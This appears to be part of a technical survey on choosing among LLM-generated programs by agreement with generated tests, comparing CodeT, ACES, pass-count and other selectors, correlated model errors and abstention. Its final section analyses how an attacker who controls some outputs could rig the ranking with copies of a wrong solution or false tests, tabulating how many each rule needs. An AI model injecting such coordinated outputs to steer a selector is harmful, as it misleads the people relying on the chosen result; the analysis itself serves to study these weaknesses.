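In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) plot correctness against pass count and find that solutions passing more generated tests are more often correct. The plots appear to combine solutions from many problems, so part of the trend may exist only because some problems are easier than others.

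Sun and colleagues' count of pairwise comparisons avoids this problem. For each MBPP task, they took every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution and checked which of the two passed each generated test. Only the correct solution passed in 30.7% of these comparisons, only the incorrect one in 10.2%, and both or neither in the other 59.1%. On HumanEval, the figures were 22.6%, 5.3% and 72.2%. Most comparisons therefore did not distinguish the two solutions, even after removing tests that every solution passes or every solution fails.

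### Baselines from the same pool

A pass@1 of 85% means little without knowing what else the same pool could have given. Three baselines are essential:

- A random sample shows how good the model is without any selection.
- The pass count shows whether a more complicated rule is worth using.
- The best available choice, which is correct whenever the pool contains a correct solution, shows how much any selector could gain.

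The random sample and the best choice give a useful scale:

$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random}}{\text{best available} - \text{random}}$$

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) reports results at both ends of this scale. The table shows pass@1 in percent for solutions from Phi-4-reasoning, a 2025 model. The fourth numeric column gives the results for the paper's method, which groups equivalent programs.

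| Benchmark and pool size | Random | CodeT | SRank | Symbolic grouping | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, 5 solutions | 73.8 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| HumanEval+, 5 solutions | 82.9 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval+, 20 solutions | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 89.6 | 94.5 |

CodeT achieved 57% of the possible gain on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+, it achieved 34% with 5 solutions and 30% with 20. The larger pool raised the best available choice by 4.9 points but CodeT's result by only 1.3, so most of the additional correct solutions went unused. The comparison omits the plain pass count, so it can't show how much of CodeT's gain came from grouping the solutions.

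The random baseline should come from the same samples as the selector's choices. With ten candidates from the small model Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) reports a pass@1 of 37.7% for a random pick, 39.7% for the candidate with the highest likelihood and 52.1% for the candidate chosen by small judge models. The judges' gain over random selection is 14.4 points. Measured against the model's ordinary single answer, which scored 36.1%, the gain would look slightly larger, at 16.0 points.

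It is also worth comparing the ranking with a better prompt. On 150 LiveCodeBench problems with GPT-4, Zhao and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 41.3% for CodeT and 48.0% for self-planning, where the model plans its solution before writing it. On APPS, CodeT reached 45.3% and self-planning 51.3%. Using the whole budget for sampling and testing may therefore help less than asking for a plan. The two methods can also be combined, but this comparison didn't include that.

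### ACES and other selectors on one pool

Sun and colleagues compared selectors on Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5-Turbo pool, which has about 200 solutions and 500 tests per problem. The version of MBPP in this pool has 427 problems. The table gives pass@1 in percent:

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 |
| MBR-exec | 72.96 | 62.12 | 70.79 |
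| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 |
| Pass count | 80.49 | 69.51 | 68.62 |
| ACES-C | 82.93 | 71.34 | 71.19 |
| ACES-O | 84.15 | 74.39 | 72.37 |
| DS3 | 81.71 | 72.56 | 75.88 |
| ACES-C with DS3 | 85.37 | 77.44 | 76.11 |
| ACES-O with DS3 | 83.54 | 75.00 | 76.58 |

On HumanEval and HumanEval+, the pass count beat CodeT and MBR-exec, which shows why evaluations need a simple baseline. On MBPP, it came last among the selectors, less than 2 points above a random sample, and CodeT overtook ACES-C. MBPP has more misleading tests, and the pass count gives them full weight.

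ACES-O had the best result on all three benchmarks among methods that only run the code. DS3 also examines the code itself, rewarding simpler programs and those that a style checker rates highly. DS3 did better than ACES-O on MBPP but worse on the other two.

Combining ACES with DS3 gave the highest scores, but which version of ACES worked better in the combination depended on the benchmark. ACES-O did slightly worse on HumanEval with DS3 than without it.

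Pool size also affects pass@1. On MBPP, Sun and colleagues varied the number of solutions while keeping the share of correct ones constant. Pass@1 for ranking by pass count fell from 70.8% with 20 solutions to 68.6% with 200, as the analysis behind B⁴ predicts.

Adding tests improved the pass-count ranking up to about 50 to 100 tests, after which it levelled off. ACES-C, which weights the tests, did better with 100 tests than the pass count did with 500 on all three benchmarks.

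### Whether a lead of six tasks is real

On HumanEval, one task is worth 0.61 percentage points. ACES-O chose a correct solution for 138 tasks, compared with 132 for the pass count, so its 3.7-point lead is 6 tasks. Its lead over the pass count is 8 tasks on HumanEval+ and 16 on MBPP. Its lead over CodeT on MBPP is only 2 tasks out of 427.

The 95% confidence interval for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks is roughly

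$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives about 79% to 90% for ACES-O on HumanEval and 74% to 87% for the pass count. The overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the methods differ, because both were tested on the same tasks. A task that is impossible for both adds uncertainty to each score without affecting the difference between them.

A paired test looks only at the tasks where one method succeeds and the other fails. If the methods are equally good, each such task is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. A lead of six tasks could come from any of these splits, among others:

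| Solved only by ACES-O | Solved only by the pass count | Two-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The lead on HumanEval is significant at the 5% level only if the pass count never succeeded on a task where ACES-O failed. Sun and colleagues report the totals but not how many tasks only one method got right, so the HumanEval result alone is weak evidence that ACES-O is better. The lead of 8 on HumanEval+ would be significant if only the pass count succeeded on up to 2 tasks, and the lead of 16 on MBPP would be significant if this happened on up to about 20.

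The HumanEval+ results also don't independently confirm the HumanEval results, because both use the same problems and solutions. Many of the 8 tasks in ACES-O's lead may be among the 6 from HumanEval.

When several solutions tie for first place, a method's score on a task can be a fraction, and McNemar's test no longer applies directly. An alternative is to repeatedly resample the tasks with replacement and recalculate the difference in scores between methods each time. The resampling has to use whole tasks, because treating 200 solutions to one problem as 200 independent observations would make the result look far more certain than it is.

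Testing more tasks doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by sampling the solutions. When Sun and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller pools from their 200 solutions, the standard deviation of pass@1 reached 1.6 points. Generating the whole pool several times is therefore worthwhile when scores are close.

A rough calculation shows how many labelled tasks a comparison needs. Let *d* be the share of tasks where exactly one of the two methods succeeds, and Δ the true difference in pass@1. For an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the number is about

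$$n \approx 7.8 \times \frac{d-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the methods differ on 10% of tasks and the true lead is 3.7 points, detecting that lead would take nearly 600 tasks. HumanEval has fewer than a third of that, so it can reliably distinguish a good selector from random choice, but not two good selectors from each other.

Trying many variants also increases the chance that one will look better by luck. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* adjusts its *p*-values for this and reports values below 0.001 when comparing teams of small models with the largest model of the same family. Reporting adjusted *p*-values would make comparisons of graph-based selectors much easier to assess.

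### Why five picks from CodeT can be worse than five random samples

On HumanEval, at least one of CodeT's top five solutions was correct for 78.30% of tasks. With five random samples, the figure was 83.15%.

CodeT's top pick was correct for 78.05% of tasks, so the next four picks added almost nothing. As with MPSC, solutions with tied scores fill the top places, and these are usually all correct or all contain the same mistake. Random samples are worse individually but more varied. If 40% of the solutions to a task are correct, five random ones include at least one correct solution about 92% of the time.

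This is partly because of how Sun and colleagues ranked the solutions for their comparison. The original CodeT procedure avoids the repetition by taking one solution from each of the top five consensus sets.

Other ranking methods have the same problem as CodeT. On MBPP, the best of five random samples scored 76.60%, while the best of the top five solutions scored 72.83% when ranked by pass count, 72.37% by ACES-C and 73.77% by ACES-O. All three methods did better than random selection when picking a single solution.

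### When agreement doesn't lead to the right answer

An average over a benchmark hides large differences between tasks. To examine them, Sun and colleagues took the 239 MBPP tasks that had both correct and incorrect solutions, and used trusted labels to calculate the mean discriminative power of each task's tests. They then divided the range into three equal bands. The table shows how many tasks each method solved with its top choice:

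| Mean discriminative power | Tasks | Pass count | ACES-C | ACES-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 136 | at least 97% | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Middle | 89 | 35 | 46 | 52 |
| Low | 14 | at most 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |

In the high band, counting passes is enough. In the low band, the tests favour incorrect solutions so strongly that reweighting them doesn't help. The choice of selector matters in the middle band, where ACES-O gained its whole lead on MBPP by solving 17 more tasks than the pass count.

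On the 52 tasks where the mean discriminative power was zero or negative, ACES-O chose a correct solution for 16 and ACES-C for 9, so even the better method was wrong on more than two-thirds of them. Wrong solutions and tests agree often on some tasks, and evaluating the selector more carefully will not make it reliable on those tasks.

The counts also imply that about 65 of the 427 tasks had no correct solution in the pool, so a perfect selector would have scored about 85%. The main comparison omits this figure. ACES-O scored 72.37%, achieving roughly 30% of the possible gain over a random sample.

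Users need labels to sort new tasks into these bands, but they can estimate how common each band is from a labelled sample. If many tasks fall into the lowest band, better tests or another source of evidence will help more than a different selector.

### Harder benchmarks

HumanEval is now too easy to show much about selectors, so results on contest problems are more useful. Sun and colleagues also tested ACES on LeetCodeDataset, using three code models from 2024 that each wrote their own solutions and tests. The table gives pass@1 in percent. The last column is calculated from the published results with and without the tasks where the solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

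| Model | Random | Pass count | ACES-C | ACES-O | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 14.64 | 14.04 | 17.54 | 15.35 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 20.54 | 23.25 | 28.07 | 21.49 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 20.68 | 17.11 | 25.00 | 19.74 | 41.2 |

For two of the three models, choosing outputs by pass count was worse than choosing at random. ACES-O, which did best on the easier benchmarks, was also worse than random for DeepSeek-Coder and worse than pass count for the larger Qwen model.

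ACES-C did best with all three, but it achieved only 11% to 26% of the possible gain. The pools contained correct solutions for 40% to 50% of the tasks, and the selectors missed most of them.

Sun and colleagues report that at least one version of ACES beat the pass count for every model and benchmark they tried. But a user has to pick a version before seeing any labels, and the better version differed between benchmarks.

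Hu, Liu and colleagues' baselines cover a larger set of 1,345 problems from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces. Each model wrote 16 solutions and 16 tests per problem:

| Model | Random | Pass count | CodeT | Output clusters | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 22.1% | 22.9% | 24.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 23.9% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 32.4% |

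The quality of the model and its tests mattered more than the choice of selector. Selecting by pass count gained 3.1 points over a random sample with the smaller model and 9.3 points with the larger one, while the three selectors were within 2.3 points of each other. On CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, 5.0% of the smaller model's solutions were correct, and the selectors raised this to only 7.1% to 7.6%.

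The pass count performed better here than on LeetCodeDataset, even though most of the tests were wrong. A wrong test doesn't affect the ranking if no solution passes it, and many wrong expected outputs match no solution's output, so the share of correct tests is a poor predictor of whether selection will work.

*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) gives another reason to keep simple baselines. It used 150 LiveCodeBench problems from contests held after the models' training data ended, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the answers. Its score combined the share of tests passed, two measures of code structure, and the verdict of a code-quality judge. Different weightings of these factors gave results within noise of each other, and one factor alone did better than the full combination.

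That study scored each chosen program by the fraction of hidden tests it passed. A program that fails 1 hidden test in 20 gets 0.95 on this scale but 0 under pass@1, so results on the two scales can't be compared directly.

### Newer models

The results for models from 2025 are mixed. Phi-4-reasoning gained 9.3 points from CodeT on LiveCodeBench with only five solutions per problem. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B with CodeT solved just one more LiveCodeBench problem out of 150, although it gained more on APPS. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) reports a substantial improvement on LiveCodeBench from choosing programs whose outputs agree with those of the other programs.

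One possible reason for the difference is the number of correct solutions in the pool. Phi-4-reasoning was right on LiveCodeBench almost three times in four, so there were many correct solutions to agree with one another, while Qwen3-4B was right about once in five. But the studies used different problems and tests, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

The strongest model in these comparisons was DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with 685 billion parameters. On a smaller set of problems, choosing among 16 solutions by pass count gave an average of 65.7%, and CoSPlay raised this to 68.2%. On CodeForces, the score rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. CoSPlay also rewrites the solutions and replaces tests between rounds, so these gains don't measure the effect of its ranking alone.

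Hu, Liu and colleagues expect pass counts to be most useful when a model is neither too weak nor too strong for the problems. If it is too weak, wrong tests dominate and a higher pass count no longer indicates a better program, while a very strong model's solutions and tests are nearly all good already, which leaves little to improve. Selection can therefore still help stronger models, but on harder problems. Results on HumanEval can't show how hard those problems need to be for the models of 2026.

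### Ranking models by how much their programs disagree

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement to evaluate models rather than to choose a program. It defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs, sampled independently, give different outputs on a random input. The model's error is the probability that one program's output differs from the correct output.

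Incoherence is at most twice the error. If each input has only one correct output, two programs can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so

$$P(\text{disagree}) \le P(\text{first is wrong}) + P(\text{second is wrong}) = 2 \times \text{error}$$

Any disagreement on such a task therefore proves that the model sometimes gets it wrong.

In the opening example, two programs drawn at random from A to E, with repeats allowed, disagree on 44% of the four inputs on average, and the error is 35%. Disagreement can prove that something is wrong, but programs can also agree on wrong outputs. If the model had produced only C and D, for example, the incoherence would be zero but the error would be 75%.

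The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on HumanEval and 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. For each task, they sampled 10 programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's own test inputs. They then ranked the models by the share of tasks with any observed disagreement and compared that ranking with the one by pass@1.

The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. With 16 models, these values correspond to typical differences of 1.8 and 1.6 places. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to order models that are close in rank. The models ranged from small ones with 8 billion parameters to the best of early 2025, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

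The results for individual tasks were much weaker. The correlation between incoherence and error across tasks averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Among the tasks where the researchers observed an error, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval, so disagreement did not reveal the error in about a third of them.

A measure can miss this many errors and still rank models well if it misses a similar share for each model. Suppose one model makes errors on 30% of tasks and another on 45%, and disagreement reveals two-thirds of these errors for each model. The measure flags 20% of tasks for the first model and 30% for the second, so it ranks them correctly. But if the second model does 100 tasks, 70 are unflagged and 15 of those contain errors, so an unflagged task has more than a one-in-five chance of containing an error.

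Average error was lower on tasks with no observed disagreement, but agreement did not guarantee correctness. On MBPP, the average error was 18.7% on these tasks, compared with 30.1% over all tasks. On HumanEval, it was 4.7%, compared with 10.5%.

Sampling more programs exposes more faulty tasks but costs more. With GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement among the programs revealed 40% of the faulty tasks with 2 programs, 72% with 10 and 81% with 50. Going from 10 to 50 programs raised the cost of the model queries from about $9 to $44. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%, so variety among the programs matters more than additional inputs.

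Temperature also has a large effect. Disagreement revealed 54% of the faulty MBPP tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 81% at 1.0. A model that samples with little randomness can therefore look better because it repeats its mistakes. Any comparison of models has to use the same sampling settings, but a model whose outputs naturally vary less still has an advantage.

Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can reliably replace evaluation against trusted answers. Their results support this for roughly ranking models on these two benchmarks, but not for choosing a program, because incoherence is a single number for a whole task and doesn't rank the solutions to it.

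## Errors that solutions and tests share

Programs that return the same output may all be correct or may share the same mistake. The most damaging mistake is misreading the task, because it can affect the tests as well as the solutions. In the running example, taking "second-largest value" to mean the second-last item of the sorted list can produce solutions C and D as well as test t4, which both solutions pass.

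### One misreading in both solutions and tests

Suppose the misreading produces two more tests like t4. In t5, [9, 9, 4] gives 9, and in t6, [6, 6, 1] gives 6. Only C and D pass these tests, so they lead A and B 4 to 3 in passes, 8 to 6 under CodeT's plain product, and 1 to 0.79 under HITS.

A wrong test does not cause this damage if no solution passes it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if the trusted solution fails it but at least one generated solution passes it. By this definition, t4, t5 and t6 are all toxic.

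A HumanEval problem shows the same kind of mistake. The task is to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The sum is awkwardly worded in the description as "sum( first index value, last index value)". Four programs instead added up every value in the list, and they passed 138 generated tests. Three correct programs passed 158. When CodeT multiplied the number of tests each group passed by the square root of the number of programs in it, the wrong group scored 276 and the correct one 274, so CodeT chose a wrong program.

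Solutions and tests can share an error even if the samples don't influence one another. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of misreading the task each time it writes a solution or a test. About 60% of the solutions will then follow the wrong reading, and about 60% of the tests that distinguish the two readings will support it. CodeT's plain product gives the wrong group 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the possible score from these tests and the correct group 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Sampling more solutions and tests makes the wrong group more likely to win. If the chance of misreading were 40%, the correct group would score higher.

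Someone could create this pattern deliberately by adding copies of a wrong solution, but here nobody is trying to mislead the ranking.

### Swapping the labels

No scoring rule can fix this by reading the pass matrix more cleverly. As in the opening example, two different tasks fit the same matrix, which now has six tests:

| | Task: second-largest distinct value | Task: second-last item of the sorted list |
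|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | A, B | C, D |
| Correct tests | t1, t2, t3 | t1, t4, t5, t6 |
| Wrong tests | t4, t5, t6 | t2, t3 |
| Result of choosing C or D | wrong | right |

A rule that uses only the matrix has the same choice probabilities on both tasks. If it chooses A or B with probability *s*, it succeeds on the first task with probability *s* and on the second with probability at most 1 − *s*. Its average success probability over the two tasks is therefore at most one half.

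A rule can still do well on real tasks if correct groups usually look different from wrong ones. Choosing the group with more passes will probably be right when models misread tasks less than half the time.

For a single task, the word "distinct" in the description or one trusted test with a repeated largest value could settle the question, but both would be information from outside the matrix.

### Independently written programs fail together

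Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote decides the output. This is very reliable if the programs fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should then both fail on only one in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance inputs, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their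 failures were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing and running code. The agents had the original task of writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers combined 23 models in five agent systems with three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 acceptance inputs.

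At least two programs failed on 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Most of the faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

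Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the single-program total. The other 47 averaged about 173.

Voting easily removes a mistake that only one program makes, but it is much less effective against a shared one. The published totals closely match a pool in which 18 of the 48 programs (37.5%) fail on the same 419 inputs. In such a pool, a vote of three programs fails on those inputs when it includes at least two of the 18, which is true of 31% of the possible triples.

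The interceptor program is a single task, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered 224 contest problems with 12 models and five programming languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. On average, 66% of the pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed inputs, the share rose to 72%.

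A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. In graph-based ranking, one model often writes every solution.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Using a different model for each sample doesn't make the errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the other (349 models). Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

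Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 chose the same wrong answer on six others.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined whether agreement is a good measure of confidence. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, for 265,000 samples in total. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the samples had the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results.

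Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Programs have no such options, so the 48% error rate doesn't carry over directly to code. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to agree on a wrong answer because they offer only a few.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of those (71%, compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each option). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong answer on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, and the difference from the expected rate could be due to chance. These samples are small, and some of the official answers may be wrong, but the results agree with those of Kim and colleagues.

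Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026) reanalysed Ding's data to see why wrong answers agree. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the resulting agreement with what Ding had observed. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong majorities on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

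In the researchers' own runs with five open-weight models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. A model that tends to give the same wrong answer can therefore produce a wrong consensus even when its samples are independent, as in the example with a 60% chance of misreading. Drawing more samples from that model doesn't remove the tendency.

### When correct answers are in the minority

Average accuracy for majority voting hides two very different situations, which Korman (2026) reported separately in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. He drew 32 samples per problem from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and kept only the problems with both correct and incorrect samples. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target using four given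 numbers.

| Benchmark | Correct samples are | Problems | Random sample | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | a majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% |
| Countdown | a minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% |
| GSM8K | a majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% |
| GSM8K | a minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% |

Voting was almost perfect when most samples were correct, but on GSM8K it was slightly worse than picking at random when correct samples were a minority.

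On Countdown, voting beat random choice even when correct samples were a minority. A correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. The GSM8K result suggests that wrong answers matched one another more often there.

Korman also trained a second model to judge how well a chain of reasoning fits its answer. This raised accuracy on the minority problems to 92.9% for Countdown and 38.3% for GSM8K. The second model's training used problems with known answers, so the method isn't label-free, but the results show that information other than agreement can help identify a correct answer even when it is in the minority.

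### Unusual solutions and tasks with several right answers

Agreement can also favour common solutions over rare but equally valid ones when the description leaves some behaviour open, such as what to return for [4, 4]. An unusual algorithm is at no disadvantage if its outputs match the others, because ranking by outputs ignores how a program is written. But a correct program that runs slowly may exceed CodeT's limit of 0.1 seconds per run.

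The bias is more direct when a score rewards similar text, as MPSC's lexical prior does. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models wrote programs less similar to those of other models, while weaker models wrote more alike. They suggest that weaker models rely on generic solutions and stronger ones handle the constraints more precisely. A score based on similar text could favour the generic solutions.

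Discarding a rare valid program does no harm to someone who needs only one, as long as the chosen program is also correct. It matters more if the chosen programs become training data, since training on them can make the common style even more common.

Tasks with several right outputs cause outright errors. Suppose ten programs must each return any prime factor of a number. For 30, three programs return 2, three return 5, and four return 30 because they don't check for primes. Six of the ten are correct, but the largest group is wrong. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) makes the general point that the most common answer can be wrong even if correct answers are more probable in total.

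A post-condition, as in MPSC, suits such a task better than a single expected value. Here it would check that the output is prime and divides the input, so it would accept both 2 and 5 but not 30.

### Mixing models

One remedy for shared errors is to take solutions or tests from different models. If another model adds two correct tests with a repeated largest value, A and B pass 5 tests and C and D pass 4. CodeT's plain product is then 10 for the correct group and 8 for the other.

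Nogueira and colleagues' results partly support mixing models. Votes among five programs from at least two models achieved 44% of the possible gain, compared with 24% for votes within one model. But single-model votes were more reliable overall, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. Strong models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they probably contributed more of the single-model groups. A good model can therefore be more reliable alone than in a mixed group.

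*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that they often made the same errors. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

It is unclear whether stronger models make better partners. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and found that accurate models had more correlated errors. Nogueira and colleagues instead counted shared failures on tests of code, and found that the strongest models had the most distinct failures.

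The amount of overlap depends on the choice of models, though. In the second study, failures overlapped far less between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash than between Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, while changing only the prompt had almost no effect. Measuring the overlap on a labelled sample of tasks is therefore better than assuming that different companies' models make different mistakes.

### Writing tests without the code

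Researchers have found evidence that models copy a program's mistakes into its tests. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) studied tests for 24 Java repositories and found that model-written oracles mainly captured what the program did rather than what it should have done. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later study in which writing tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%.

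Pass rate and code coverage, two common measures of test quality, can hide errors that solutions and tests share. A test that expects the faulty behaviour passes on the faulty code and covers it, so it scores well on both measures.

Leaving the code out of the prompt helps keep its errors out of the tests. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote test oracles for ten real Java bugs, using only a written requirement for each. The oracles agreed more with the requirement than with the program under test. But the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty code with the fixed version, so it described exactly the behaviour that the bug affected. Ordinary task descriptions are often less clear.

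A model can misread a problem description both when it writes a solution and when it writes the tests, even if it can't see the solution while writing the tests. CodeT hides the solution in this way, but misunderstood descriptions still caused most of the failures that Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined.

A slow brute-force reference program can catch mistakes in a clever algorithm. In the interceptor experiment, for example, searching many possible centres for a circle that contains all three points would probably expose the faulty geometry. But a brute-force program has the same weakness when the model misreads the task. A model that misreads "second-largest value" will write a brute-force program that also returns 7 for [7, 7, 2].

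To keep the model from repeating the mistake, semantic triangulation has it also solve a transformed version of the problem, then checks whether the two solutions are consistent. In the example, the transformed problem could be to write a program that decides whether exactly one distinct value in a list is larger than a given value. For [7, 7, 2], that program should accept A's answer of 2 and reject C's answer of 7.

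*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* proves that semantic triangulation can give more confidence than a plurality vote, assuming that models don't repeat the same error on the transformed task. This assumption is plausible for coding slips, but less so when the original description is ambiguous and the transformed one keeps the ambiguity.

### Finding an input that separates the leading groups

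Searching for more inputs, as ExPairT-LLM does, helps when a wrong program and a correct one give the same outputs on the inputs tried so far. It can't settle a shared misreading by itself, because the wrong and correct programs are already in separate groups. A and C give different outputs on [7, 7, 2], and a hundred similar inputs wouldn't reveal which program is right.

Such an input is still useful because it reduces the problem to whether [7, 7, 2] should give 2 or 7. A person who understands the task can answer this without reading any code, and that one answer decides between the two groups. Asking the same model is less reliable because it may misread the task again.

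One trusted test can be valuable, as it was for MPSC on HumanEval, but its input should be one on which the leading groups disagree. In the example, a trusted answer for [1, 2, 3] would not help choose between A and C because both return 2.

### Abstaining when the scores are close

A selector can also decline to choose when the two best groups have similar scores. This would have prevented the sorting error described above, but it would have rejected CodeT's correct choice in the problem about removing vowels, where the two scores were also less than 1% apart.

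Ding's results show how much accuracy a selector gains by answering only when agreement is high. At 80% agreement, the second most common answer can have at most 20% of the samples, so the gap is always wide. The table shows results on GPQA:

| Model | Correct, all results | Share with at least 80% agreement | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
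| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 64% |

For GPT-4.1, abstaining on nearly a quarter of the results raised accuracy by only 4 points. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, abstaining on 41% raised it by 14 points. Agreement is therefore a useful guide to when to abstain for some models but nearly useless for others, and labelled tasks are needed to tell which. The Claude figures come from a smaller experiment with 10 samples per question.

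Abstaining works best when a model's outputs are split between two readings of the task, because both groups then get substantial support. It fails when the model nearly always misreads the task. If 90% of the solutions and 90% of the distinguishing tests follow the wrong reading, CodeT's score on those tests, the number of solutions times the number of tests they pass, is 81 times as high for the wrong group as for the right one.

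## Inflating a score with copies, easy tests and coordinated outputs

A party who controls some of the outputs can deliberately produce the same patterns that shared errors produce by accident. This party could be the provider of one of several models, or someone who can insert instructions into a model's prompt. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that consults five agents, three of which recommend a sponsored hotel with too few rooms for the group.

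An attacker on a solution-test graph has less freedom than a web spammer, who can link their own page to any other, because a solution gets an edge to a test only by passing it. But the attacker may be able to add both solutions and tests, and a copy of a program passes every test the original passes.

### Copies and false tests

Suppose the attacker wants the ranking to choose C's program in the running example. They can add copies of C, or more tests with the same error as t4. The table shows how many of each it takes before C ranks strictly above A:

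| Rule | Extra copies of C | Extra tests like t4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass count | never | 2 |
| PageRank, α = 0.85 | never | 1 |
| Cluster size (AlphaCode, MBR-exec) | 1 | never |
| Soft MBR-exec | 2 | never |
| CodeT, plain product | 2 | 2 |
| CodeT, square root | 3 | 2 |
| HITS | 3 | 2 |
| SRank, with size × tests | 3 | 3 |

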